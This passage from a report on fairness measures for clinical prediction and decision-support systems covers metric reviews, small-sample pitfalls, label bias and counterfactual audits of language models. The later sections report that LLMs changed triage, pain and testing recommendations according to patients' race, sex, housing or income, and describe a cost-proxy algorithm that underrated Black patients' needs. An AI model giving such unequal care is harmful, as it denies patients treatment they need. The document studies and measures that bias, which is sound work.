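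Subgroup net benefit also has a weakness. Almost any useful system will narrow the gap when the worse-off group has more illness to treat. Suppose sensitivity in Group A were only 60%, with the same positive predictive value as before. Group A would score 0.775, and the gap would still shrink from 0.150 to 0.125, even though the system missed 40% of sick patients in Group A and only 20% in Group B. An evaluator should therefore report each group's sensitivity as well. The result also depends on the threshold and λ, and people can reasonably disagree about both.

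### Which measures reviewers recommend

The most thorough assessment of these measures for clinical use is a Lancet Digital Health review by Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They screened 820 records and found 63 measures in 42 papers. Only 19 of the measures were designed for healthcare. Sixty-one compare groups, and the other two test whether similar individuals get similar predictions.

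Matos and colleagues sort the measures with three questions. One is whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. If not, because they may reflect unequal access to care for example, an evaluator can use one of 15 measures that ignore outcomes, such as demographic parity. The other 48 compare performance against recorded outcomes. Another question is whether to assess predicted risks or the flags that result from a threshold. The last is which aspect of performance matters, and here the choice is very uneven:

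| What the evaluator assesses | Aspect of performance | Number of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | Ranking sick patients above well ones | 12 |
| Predicted risks | Calibration | 5 |
| Predicted risks | Overall closeness to the outcomes | 5 |
| Flags | One part of the results, such as sensitivity | 18 |
| Flags | A summary, such as accuracy | 7 |
| Flags | Clinical usefulness | 1 |

Only one of the 63 measures, subgroup net benefit, assesses clinical usefulness. The others do not directly measure whether using the system does patients more good than harm. Matos and colleagues suspect that developers prefer measures based on recorded outcomes and thresholds partly because these are easy to calculate.

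The reviewers judged each measure as recommended under stated conditions, to be used with caution, or inadvisable. Their verdicts on the six measures in this section are:

| Measure | Verdict | Main condition or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Only if the groups do not differ in risk and the share of patients flagged matters |
| Equal opportunity | Use with caution | Report it together with false positive rates |
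| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine two error rates in one number |
| Predictive parity | Use with caution | Report it together with the share of unflagged patients who are well |
| Calibration within groups | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | Only with a clear clinical rationale; needs more testing |

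They also recommend comparing how well the model ranks patients in each group, provided the evaluator checks calibration too. They recommend a version of demographic parity that compares only patients who are alike in legitimate respects, such as their other illnesses. They advise against comparing overall accuracy, because it gives missed illness and false alarms equal weight.

Matos and colleagues object to equalized odds, but *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, and *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, a systematic review, both list it among the measures to apply. The objection is mainly to merging sensitivity and the false positive rate into one figure, so a developer can meet it and still follow the other advice by reporting both rates separately for each group.

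These verdicts are expert opinion, and Matos and colleagues did not test them in simulations or on patient data. Several rely on earlier guidance that two of the same researchers helped write. Matos and colleagues' objection that thresholds are often arbitrary is also weaker when there is a good clinical reason for one. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, for instance, compares error rates at a 5% risk threshold, which its researchers set low because sensitivity is critical when doctors are watching for a cancer's return.

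Matos and colleagues advise making sure that a model performs acceptably in every group before considering whether it performs equally well across groups. Sensitivities of 90% in one group and 85% in another may be safer for everyone than 60% in both. Researchers are still developing fairness measures. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes new measures of how well a model ranks patients from different groups.

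### How seldom published models report them

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) examined highly cited papers from high-impact journals, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness measure. The reviewers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better, because fairness measures were already well known when the pandemic began. Six of the cardiovascular papers and two of the COVID-19 papers used separate models for men and women, but that does not show the models work equally well for both.

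The count of zero partly reflects a strict definition. The reviewers say it was fairly common for papers to compare a model's performance between groups, for example how well it ranked patients within each sex. Matos and colleagues would count a calculated difference in performance between groups as a fairness measure. The sample was also small, covered only two diseases and ended in 2023. The count is good evidence that prominent researchers rarely used formal fairness measures, but not that they ignored differences between groups.

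Reviews of other fields found similar gaps. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a study in which five of 84 papers (6%) on surgical decision support reported any analysis of equity. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, 18 of 23 studies addressed equity in some way, but few formally evaluated fairness.

Research on fairness is also patchy. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, mapped the medical fields, patient characteristics and methods that researchers had studied. They found little work in many fields, a narrow range of characteristics, a heavy emphasis on equal performance between groups and little involvement of clinicians. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the same review, lists kidney medicine,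 anaesthesiology and rheumatology among the neglected fields. It also reports that 25 papers did not specify which patient characteristics they addressed. A developer in a neglected field may have no established practice to follow when choosing a fairness measure.

### Recording the choice of measure

No calculation can settle which measure is right. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending how to resolve the conflict. Someone has to judge which errors matter most, based on what happens after an alert. If the alert leads to a cheap blood test, missed illness is probably the greater harm, which is a reason to compare sensitivity across groups. If it leads to a biopsy, false positives matter more. If doctors discuss the predicted risk with patients, it needs to be calibrated in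 every group.

*A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that defining fairness as equality is not always reasonable in medicine, because some group differences have clinical justifications. This is right, but a developer could easily use it to excuse a gap between groups if they did not have to state the justification.

In the preprint of their review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers define and justify every choice of measure. They want patients, carers, clinicians and policymakers to take part in the choice, and consider it unacceptable for a small, unrepresentative group to define fairness for everyone. The choice of measure therefore needs its own design record, listing who took part, their reasons and the alternatives they rejected.

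The record should also state how large a gap between groups the team will accept. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* set a limit of 0.10 in advance for differences in error rates. At that limit, for every 100 people with cognitive impairment, the system could miss ten more in one group than in another. That may be acceptable if everyone will be screened again next year, but not if the screening is their only chance of a diagnosis.

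When a team chose its fairness measure matters as much as why. After seeing the results in the invented example, a developer could report a pass by choosing equal opportunity or predictive parity, and a hostile critic could report a failure by choosing equalized odds. The team could instead have written before the test that it would compare sensitivity, because an alert leads only to a blood test, and that it would accept a gap of up to five percentage points and require at least 75% in each group. The system would then pass, and the team would still publish the false positive rates of 22.9% and 9.4%. A reviewer who thought the blood tests were a greater burden than the team had assumed could challenge the team's reason for comparing sensitivity.

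## Why a calculated fairness measure can mislead

A team can choose a sensible fairness measure in advance, calculate it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about its system. The data may include too few patients from one group to reveal a gap, or the recorded outcome may be a poor guide to who needs care. In an assurance case, these problems are usually undercutting defeaters, because the figures are accurate but do not support the claim of fairness.

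### Groups with too few sick patients

Suppose 40 patients in a group have the condition and a CDSS flags 32 of them. Its measured sensitivity is 80%, but a different 40 patients would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Wilson's method, which works well for small samples, gives a range of 65% to 90% here. If the system had flagged 320 of 400, the range would be 76% to 84%.

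Only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity, so even a large group may contain too few to estimate it reliably. At a base rate of 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,000 patients to find 40 who have the condition.

When one group has few sick patients, a significance test will often miss a real difference in sensitivity. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in Group A and 70% in Group B, and the evaluator has 400 sick patients from Group A but only 40 from Group B. A standard test would detect the difference only about one time in three. The evaluator would usually report "no significant difference", although the system misses 30% of Group B's sick patients and 20% of Group A's.

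*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology software, estimates that a study of tuberculosis detection would need 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. One published study had 139 infected patients in total. Even with 139 of each sex, the difference in sensitivity between the sexes would be uncertain by about seven points in either direction.

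Small groups can also make a correction look successful. In *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction*, researchers trained a model to narrow the gap in sensitivity between age groups and tested it on five random splits of the data. The gap narrowed in three, widened in one and stayed the same in one. Each test set contained only 9 to 13 people over 50 with diabetes, so one extra correct prediction raised that group's sensitivity by 8 to 11 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the average improvement of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

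Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested fairness audits on synthetic patient records with built-in disparities. They point out that when an audit finds no gap, there may be no gap, the audit may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small, and the printed result looks the same in each case. They therefore report the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably have detected:

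smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of sick patients in the smallest group and *p* is an assumed rate of 0.3. The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The smallest age group had about 30 sick patients, so the smallest detectable gap was 33 percentage points. The measured gap between age groups was 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. This result is not evidence of equal treatment, because the audit could easily have missed a gap twice as large. The formula is only a rough guide, though. For disability, the audit found significant gaps well below the calculated minimum.

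A developer who wants to claim equality should test for it directly. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* proposes setting the largest acceptable gap in advance and claiming equality only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. This standard is hard to meet. In the earlier invented example, the CDSS found 240 of 300 sick patients in Group A and 120 of 150 in Group B. Suppose the team would accept a gap of five percentage points. The measured gap is zero, but its 90% confidence interval, the usual choice for this kind of test, extends 6.6 points in each direction, so the system would fail. If sensitivity really is 80% in both groups, the team would need about 1,100 sick patients in each to have an 80% chance of passing.

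Few hospitals have that many, so a developer may have to pool records from several hospitals or report the comparison as unresolved. Developers can also leave out very small groups. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance, did not score groups with fewer than 30 observations or fewer than five with either outcome. Leaving these groups out avoids almost meaningless percentages, but the report should name them. In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease*, accuracy was 100% for patients aged 40 or over, but there were only four of them. The 95% interval for four out of four is 51% to 100%, and the researchers rightly drew no conclusion about fairness.

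### Unknown ethnicity and overlapping groups

*Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that even when hospitals record race and ethnicity, the entries may be missing or incorrect. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes a kidney-injury dataset of 20,413 patients in which ethnicity is unknown for 2,237. That is more than the number of Black patients (1,584) and over four times the number of Asian patients (508).

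Leaving out patients of unknown ethnicity can hide a gap between groups, particularly if those patients see doctors least. Suppose a system flags 40 of the 50 sick patients recorded as Group B, and 8 of the 20 sick patients whose group is unknown. Group B's measured sensitivity is 80%, but if all 20 belong to Group B, its true sensitivity is 48 of 70, or 69%. An evaluator can report both figures, and can also show results for patients of unknown ethnicity separately.

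Errors in recorded ethnicity tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% in Group A and 60% in Group B. If one in five sick patients recorded as Group B really belongs to Group A, and one in ten recorded as Group A really belongs to Group B, the measured sensitivities will be 78% and 64%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20. The developer could estimate the error rate by asking a sample of patients to state their ethnicity and comparing their answers with the records.

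Every patient also belongs to several groups. In the invented figures below, the system is equally sensitive for men and women, and for Black and White patients, but its sensitivity differs across combinations of sex and race.

| Sick patients flagged | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80% |
| Black | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 80% |
| Both groups | 80% | 80% | 80% |

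Roy and colleagues cite a study in which chest X-ray models missed disease most often in patients who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group, even when the models' overall ranking scores exceeded 0.90.

Evaluators who test every combination of patient characteristics soon have too few patients in some combinations, as the Deterioration Index researchers did. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic records, the largest average gap, 70 points, was between combinations of race and insurance. But the smallest combination contained only about three sick patients, and the formula gave a smallest detectable gap of 102 points, which is larger than any gap can be. Evaluators could more realistically choose a few combinations in advance, for stated clinical or social reasons, and include enough patients to test those.

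### A model that predicted cost instead of need

Even a large test with complete records can mislead if the recorded outcome is wrong. Label bias occurs when there is a systematic gap between the recorded outcome a model predicts and the health need it stands for, and that gap differs between groups. The best-known case is a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its use at a large academic hospital in the United States.

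The hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nursing and primary care appointments. It automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to the patient's doctor and asked the doctor to consider enrolment. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year's insurance claims, and did not use race.

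Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score, first on the later cost of their care and then on how ill they were.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

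The algorithm was well calibrated for cost among both Black and White patients, so an evaluator who checked only cost could have called it fair. But it underestimated Black patients' health needs. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. At any given score, they also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease.

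The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference averaged $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but barriers such as poor transport, distrust of the health system or doctors' biases may have kept some from getting care. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, since the costs reflected unequal access.

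To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

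The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
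| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, in exchange for a moderate loss in identifying expensive ones.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the model to predict a combination of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the choice of outcome caused most of the bias, although a model trained partly on health was bound to do better on a measure of health. Recorded conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The blood pressure and laboratory results make the finding more convincing because they show how severe the illnesses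 were.

A recorded diagnosis can mislead in the same way as cost. Suppose 100 people in a group have a disease but doctors have diagnosed only 60 of them. A CDSS flags 48 of the 60, and 8 of the 40 that doctors missed. An evaluator would calculate a sensitivity of 80% from the recorded diagnoses, but the true figure is 56%. Measuring devices can introduce similar errors. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model trained to predict oximeter readings would learn that error, and a test against the same readings would not reveal it.

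The best protection against a misleading fairness measure is to compare predictions with a second measure of need that has different weaknesses, though a calculation can only compare outcomes that someone has thought to record. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has developers ask whether the outcome is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers a way to compare possible outcomes early and tests it on 1,024 records from a cost dataset (3% of those available).

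### Unequal results from the best possible model

Label bias can hide unfairness, but a fairness measure can also make a fair system look unfair. The best possible predictor gives each patient exactly the risk that the available information implies. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this predictor will generally perform unequally when groups differ, however much data the developer collects.

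One of their cases is covariate shift, in which the same test result means the same risk in every group, but some results are more common in one group than in another. In the invented example below, the model uses only each patient's test result and flags anyone whose risk is at least 20%.

| Test result | Risk | Group A: patients | Group A: sick | Group B: patients | Group B: sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
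| Low | 10% | 400 | 40 | 700 | 70 |
| Medium | 30% | 300 | 90 | 200 | 60 |
| High | 60% | 300 | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 310 | 1,000 | 190 |

The model flags everyone with a medium or high result. It finds 270 of the 310 sick patients in Group A (87%) but only 120 of the 190 in Group B (63%). Every predicted risk is correct, but sensitivity is lower in Group B because a larger share of its sick patients have low test results, and no model limited to this test could predict their risk better.

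Pfohl and colleagues suggest a weighted evaluation to check for this. The evaluator pools patients from both groups and weights them so that their mix of test results matches Group B's. Of the 1,100 patients with a low result, 700 are in Group B, so each of the 1,100 counts as 700 ÷ 1,100 of a patient. Each patient with a medium result counts as 200 ÷ 500, and each with a high result as 100 ÷ 400. The weighted population has 190 sick patients, of whom the model flags 120, or 63%. This equals Group B's actual sensitivity, so the different mix of test results explains the gap. If Group B's actual sensitivity were 50%, the evaluator would need another explanation for the remaining 13 points.

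Another case is label shift, in which the groups have different base rates, but sick patients have similar test results in both groups, as do well patients. The first invented example in this report fits this pattern if each flag is treated as a positive test, since sensitivity was 75% in both groups but the base rates were 20% and 10%. A model that is not given the patient's group will assign a risk of 57% to everyone with a positive test, although the true risk is 65% in Group A and 45% in Group B.

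Including each patient's group as an input corrects the model's risk estimates. But if the threshold is 50%, the corrected model will flag only the Group A patients with positive tests. Sensitivity will be 75% in Group A and zero in Group B, even though the predictions are more accurate. The team should then reconsider the threshold, since a sensitivity of zero makes the system useless to Group B.

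For label shift, the evaluator can weight patients by whether they have the condition, but this explains the differences only if the model does not use group membership. Neither kind of weighting is enough when the same test result implies different risks in different groups for some unmeasured reason, or when a disease affects the groups' test results differently. In these cases, a model that uses group membership should predict better. If it gives the best possible predictions for each group, differences in the groups' mix of predicted risks will explain the remaining gaps.

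Pfohl and colleagues confirmed most of these patterns in simulations, with 20,000 test cases for each setting. They also applied the method to Californian census data, predicting people's incomes and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the input variables explained more of the gaps for income than for insurance. The study used no clinical data, so it does not show how often such differences explain gaps in real CDSS.

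Developers could misuse this argument, because a weighted evaluation cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one that ignores group membership. In the covariate-shift example, a model that flagged only patients with high results would miss far more sick people, but weighting would still fully explain the gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend reporting weighted results in addition to ordinary subgroup results. "Best possible" also means best with the information supplied. A second test might find many of the sick Group B patients whose first result was low, so a gap that the data explain can still be a reason to collect better data.

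Selection bias is harder to correct. It arises when the patients in the data differ systematically from those on whom clinicians will use the system. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues included 80% of people without the condition in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in the first group and 25% in the second. If each group had 200 sick people among 1,000, the data would include 100 sick people among 740 in the first group (14%) and 50 among 690 in the second (7%). A model could match these data perfectly and still understate risk in both groups, more so in the second.

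No calculation on those records alone can reveal the problem, and Pfohl and colleagues show that weighting may also fail unless the evaluator knows how the selection worked. The best predictor still gives correct risks if selection depends only on information that the model uses, but not if selection depends on the condition as well as the group. A hospital could check by testing a random sample of the people its records leave out. Otherwise, the assurance case should state the assumption about selection so that a reviewer can challenge it.

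### Ranking scores that hide errors between groups

Evaluators often summarise a model by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen well one. They commonly calculate it separately for each group, which can hide a serious error. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 60% for sick patients and 40% for well patients in Group A, but 30% for sick patients and 10% for well patients in Group B. The AUC is a perfect 1.0 within each group. Yet every well patient in Group A ranks above every sick patient in Group B, and with a threshold of 35% the system flags all of Group A and none of Group B.

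Wang and colleagues therefore propose a group-level score that includes every pair of one sick and one well patient where at least one of the two belongs to the group. They applied it to PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years, using the records of 166,088 US patients. They also used the concordance index, a similar score that accounts for when patients fall ill.

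| Score | Hispanic or Latino | Not Hispanic or Latino |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, within group | 0.781 | 0.777 |
| AUC, group-level | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Concordance index, within group | 0.779 | 0.789 |
| Concordance index, group-level | 0.841 | 0.775 |

The within-group scores are almost the same for both groups, while the group-level scores differ clearly. However, PREVENT appears to rank Hispanic patients worse than others on the group-level AUC but better on the group-level concordance index. The results for Asian patients and people with public insurance conflict in a similar way. This is surprising because the AUC and concordance index nearly agree within groups. A reviewer should ask for an explanation before using either measure as evidence about who is worse off.

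The group-level score can also fail to show which group is harmed. In the example with the perfect within-group AUCs, if the groups are the same size and have the same base rate, the group-level AUC is 0.67 for both. This indicates a problem, but not that Group B bears the harm, because both groups' scores include the same misranked pairs. Separate scores for each pairing of groups would show this, but Wang and colleagues consider them impractical when there are many groups, since three groups already need nine scores. A simpler solution is to report calibration, and sensitivity at the threshold clinicians will use, alongside any ranking score.

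The Crohn's disease study shows why the threshold matters. Its model ranked the 22 patients under 16 perfectly but, at the threshold used, missed both patients who did not respond to the drug.

Average calibration error can also hide large errors within particular bands of predicted risk. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic records, predicted and observed risks differed by about 7 percentage points on average, but by 34 points in the worst band. Some of that difference is probably chance, because splitting a small group into ten bands leaves few patients in each. A calibration plot with confidence intervals would let readers judge which errors are real.

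### Equal results through worse care

A developer can level down by changing a threshold, without discarding alerts at random. Suppose two groups each have 200 sick patients, and a CDSS finds 180 of them in Group A and 150 in Group B. The developer could equalise sensitivity by lowering the threshold for Group B until the system finds 180 there too, which would also produce more false alarms. Raising the threshold for Group A until the system finds only 150 would equalise sensitivity as well, but it would leave 30 more sick patients in Group A without an alert, and its only benefit would be fewer false alarms there.

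Software that searches for equal error rates may level down unless the developer forbids it. Roy and colleagues' search set a separate threshold for each group and narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs on synthetic data, by an average of 28.5 percentage points. The search had to keep overall accuracy to at least 96% of its original level. That rule does not protect each group, because accuracy can stay high while a system misses most sick patients, as probably happened with the hypertension predictor.

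To rule this out, a developer should publish each group's sensitivity and false positive rate before and after the change, not just the gap between groups. They can also set a rule in advance that no group's sensitivity may fall below its original level without a clinical justification.

Such a rule does not suit a programme with a fixed number of places, where giving more to one group means giving fewer to another. In Obermeyer and colleagues' simulation, White patients lost places to sicker Black patients. This was not levelling down, because the places went to people with greater need.

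### Choosing the comparison after seeing the results

A fairness measure chosen in advance can still mislead if the developer remains free to choose the threshold and the groups. In the invented results below, sensitivity falls in both groups as the threshold rises, but at different rates.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, Group A | Sensitivity, Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
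| 15% | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 20% | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| 25% | 62% | 68% | 6 points |

A developer who picks 20% after seeing this table can report perfect equality. But if doctors would have chosen 10% on clinical grounds, the developer has also accepted many more missed cases in both groups without saying so.

Merging groups can also hide a gap in sensitivity. Suppose a system flags 12 of 20 sick patients of Bangladeshi origin (60%) and 72 of 80 of Indian origin (90%). Combining the two into one South Asian group gives 84 of 100 (84%). If sensitivity for White patients is also 84%, the developer can report no gap. The 60% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 20 patients, but that is a reason to collect more data rather than leave the figure out.

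A search for unfairness can also find gaps that don't exist. If a system treats all groups equally and a critic makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to be significant at the 0.25% level. This makes real gaps in small groups even harder to detect. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the correction and the test's power to detect a gap.

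Searching for unexpected gaps is still worthwhile, because nobody can name every vulnerable group in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) used an algorithm to find groups of hospital patients for whom models predicting risk of death performed unusually well or badly, then measured performance again in separate data. A developer can do the same and treat any gap as provisional until it reappears in new patients.

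Standard reporting also leaves less room for choice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures and lists four items as essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition. The guidance covers performance in general, but a developer could publish all four for every group named in advance, along with sensitivity and false positive rates at the chosen threshold. If the team later changes the threshold or merges two groups, it should publish the results for both versions and record why it made the change.

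## Tests of language-model decision support

Evaluators can calculate sensitivity or calibration only when a system gives each patient a flag or a predicted risk. A CDSS built on a large language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate text) may instead answer a doctor's question in sentences. For a 62-year-old man with chest pain, it might suggest an electrocardiogram, a blood test, aspirin and a conversation about stress.

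To measure an error rate, an evaluator has to decide what counts as an error. There may be no single correct answer, because two good doctors might order different tests. There is also no threshold to hold constant. The task changes too, because the same model may suggest a diagnosis for one patient and a drug dose for the next.

One solution is to restrict the model's answer. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* used published cases with known diagnoses, so its researchers could compare accuracy directly. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, researchers asked for the ten most likely diagnoses in order, the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss, and the next steps.

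Tests that restrict a model's answers may not reflect normal use. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, the models had to name one diagnosis and nothing else. The researchers note that clinicians usually ask more open questions, and that forcing a single answer may amplify bias because the model cannot indicate uncertainty.

### Changing one detail about a patient

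Most researchers avoid the need for a correct answer by comparing a model with itself. They take one vignette (a short written case), change only the patient's stated identity and see whether the recommendation changes. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did this as follows:

1. They wrote a case, such as a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left side, vomiting and blood in the urine.
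2. They made eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and left every other word the same.
3. They asked each model to rate the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choose a type of painkiller, from none to a strong opioid.
4. They repeated each request several times, because language models choose their words partly at random.
5. They subtracted the White man's result from each other patient's result on the same case, and averaged the differences.
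6. They checked how much the answers varied when nothing changed, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) starts from a case that states no identity, adds one phrase at a time, for example about housing or insurance, and tells the model to consider only clinical severity. Any added text might change an answer, so an evaluator using this design should also test a neutral addition. The results may not apply to a hospital that leaves out the instruction about severity.

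### Answers that change for no reason

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu (2026) ran 16 invented cases through a clinical agent (a language model that chooses actions) ten times each without changing anything. The agent chose different actions in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. This rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs.

Many studies report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the patient's identity changes. Without the rate for identical runs, nobody can tell how much of it is bias. Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability *p* for a White patient and *q* for a Black patient with the same symptoms. Two runs for the White patient differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs for the Black patient with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). For one run of each:

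flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = average of the two identical-run rates + (*p* − *q*)²

If *p* is 60% and *q* is 50%, identical runs differ 48% and 50% of the time, an average of 49%. The flip rate is 50%, so a ten-point gap in treatment adds only one point. Bellibatlu concludes that a flip rate within the range of random variation is not evidence of fairness, and that evaluators should test the direction of the changes. In this example, they would compare how often switching from the White patient to the Black patient removes the opioid with how often it adds one.

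*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested whether five language models changed their urgency ratings of emergency patients when the patient's sex was swapped. Young and Matthews report that the share of ratings that changed, or flip rate, ranged from 9.9% to 43.8% across the models. They left repeat tests of four models for future work, so the flip rate alone cannot separate bias from random variation in those four. Two models showed a clear tendency to rate women as less urgent than men, which is better evidence of bias than a high flip rate.

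### From Omar and colleagues to newer models

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest altered-vignette study in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six for each combination of model, case and background. Half the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*.

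The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple comparisons. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that changing the instructions reduced bias in 67% of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

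This is strong evidence that the models responded to identity, but the ratio alone does not show how many patients would be affected. If the models recommended a mental health assessment for 2 in 100 other patients, six times that rate would be 12 in 100, and if they recommended one for 10 in 100, it would be 60 in 100. With 1.7 million answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, and Mount Sinai describes the models as changing their decisions only "occasionally".

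Several tests in 2026 found smaller differences or none. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, using six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. They made 1,386 comparisons with the White male patient, and no difference remained significant after correction across the whole study. When they corrected only within each model, six differences remained significant, all showing higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients.

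The results are good evidence that pain ratings were nearly equal, because on the 50 clinician-written cases the researchers could rule out average differences of more than about a quarter of a point. For opioids, they could rule out only differences larger than about 16 percentage points. Many of the cases may also have been too clear-cut to reveal bias, since nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time. The commercial models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were smaller or older than the best available in November 2026.

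The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The White man got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital therefore needs results for the exact version it will use.

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, found consistent but very small differences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's outlook 0.04 points better than men's on a five-point scale. GPT-5.4 showed no effect of sex, but its stated confidence was about half a point out of 100 higher for Hispanic patients.

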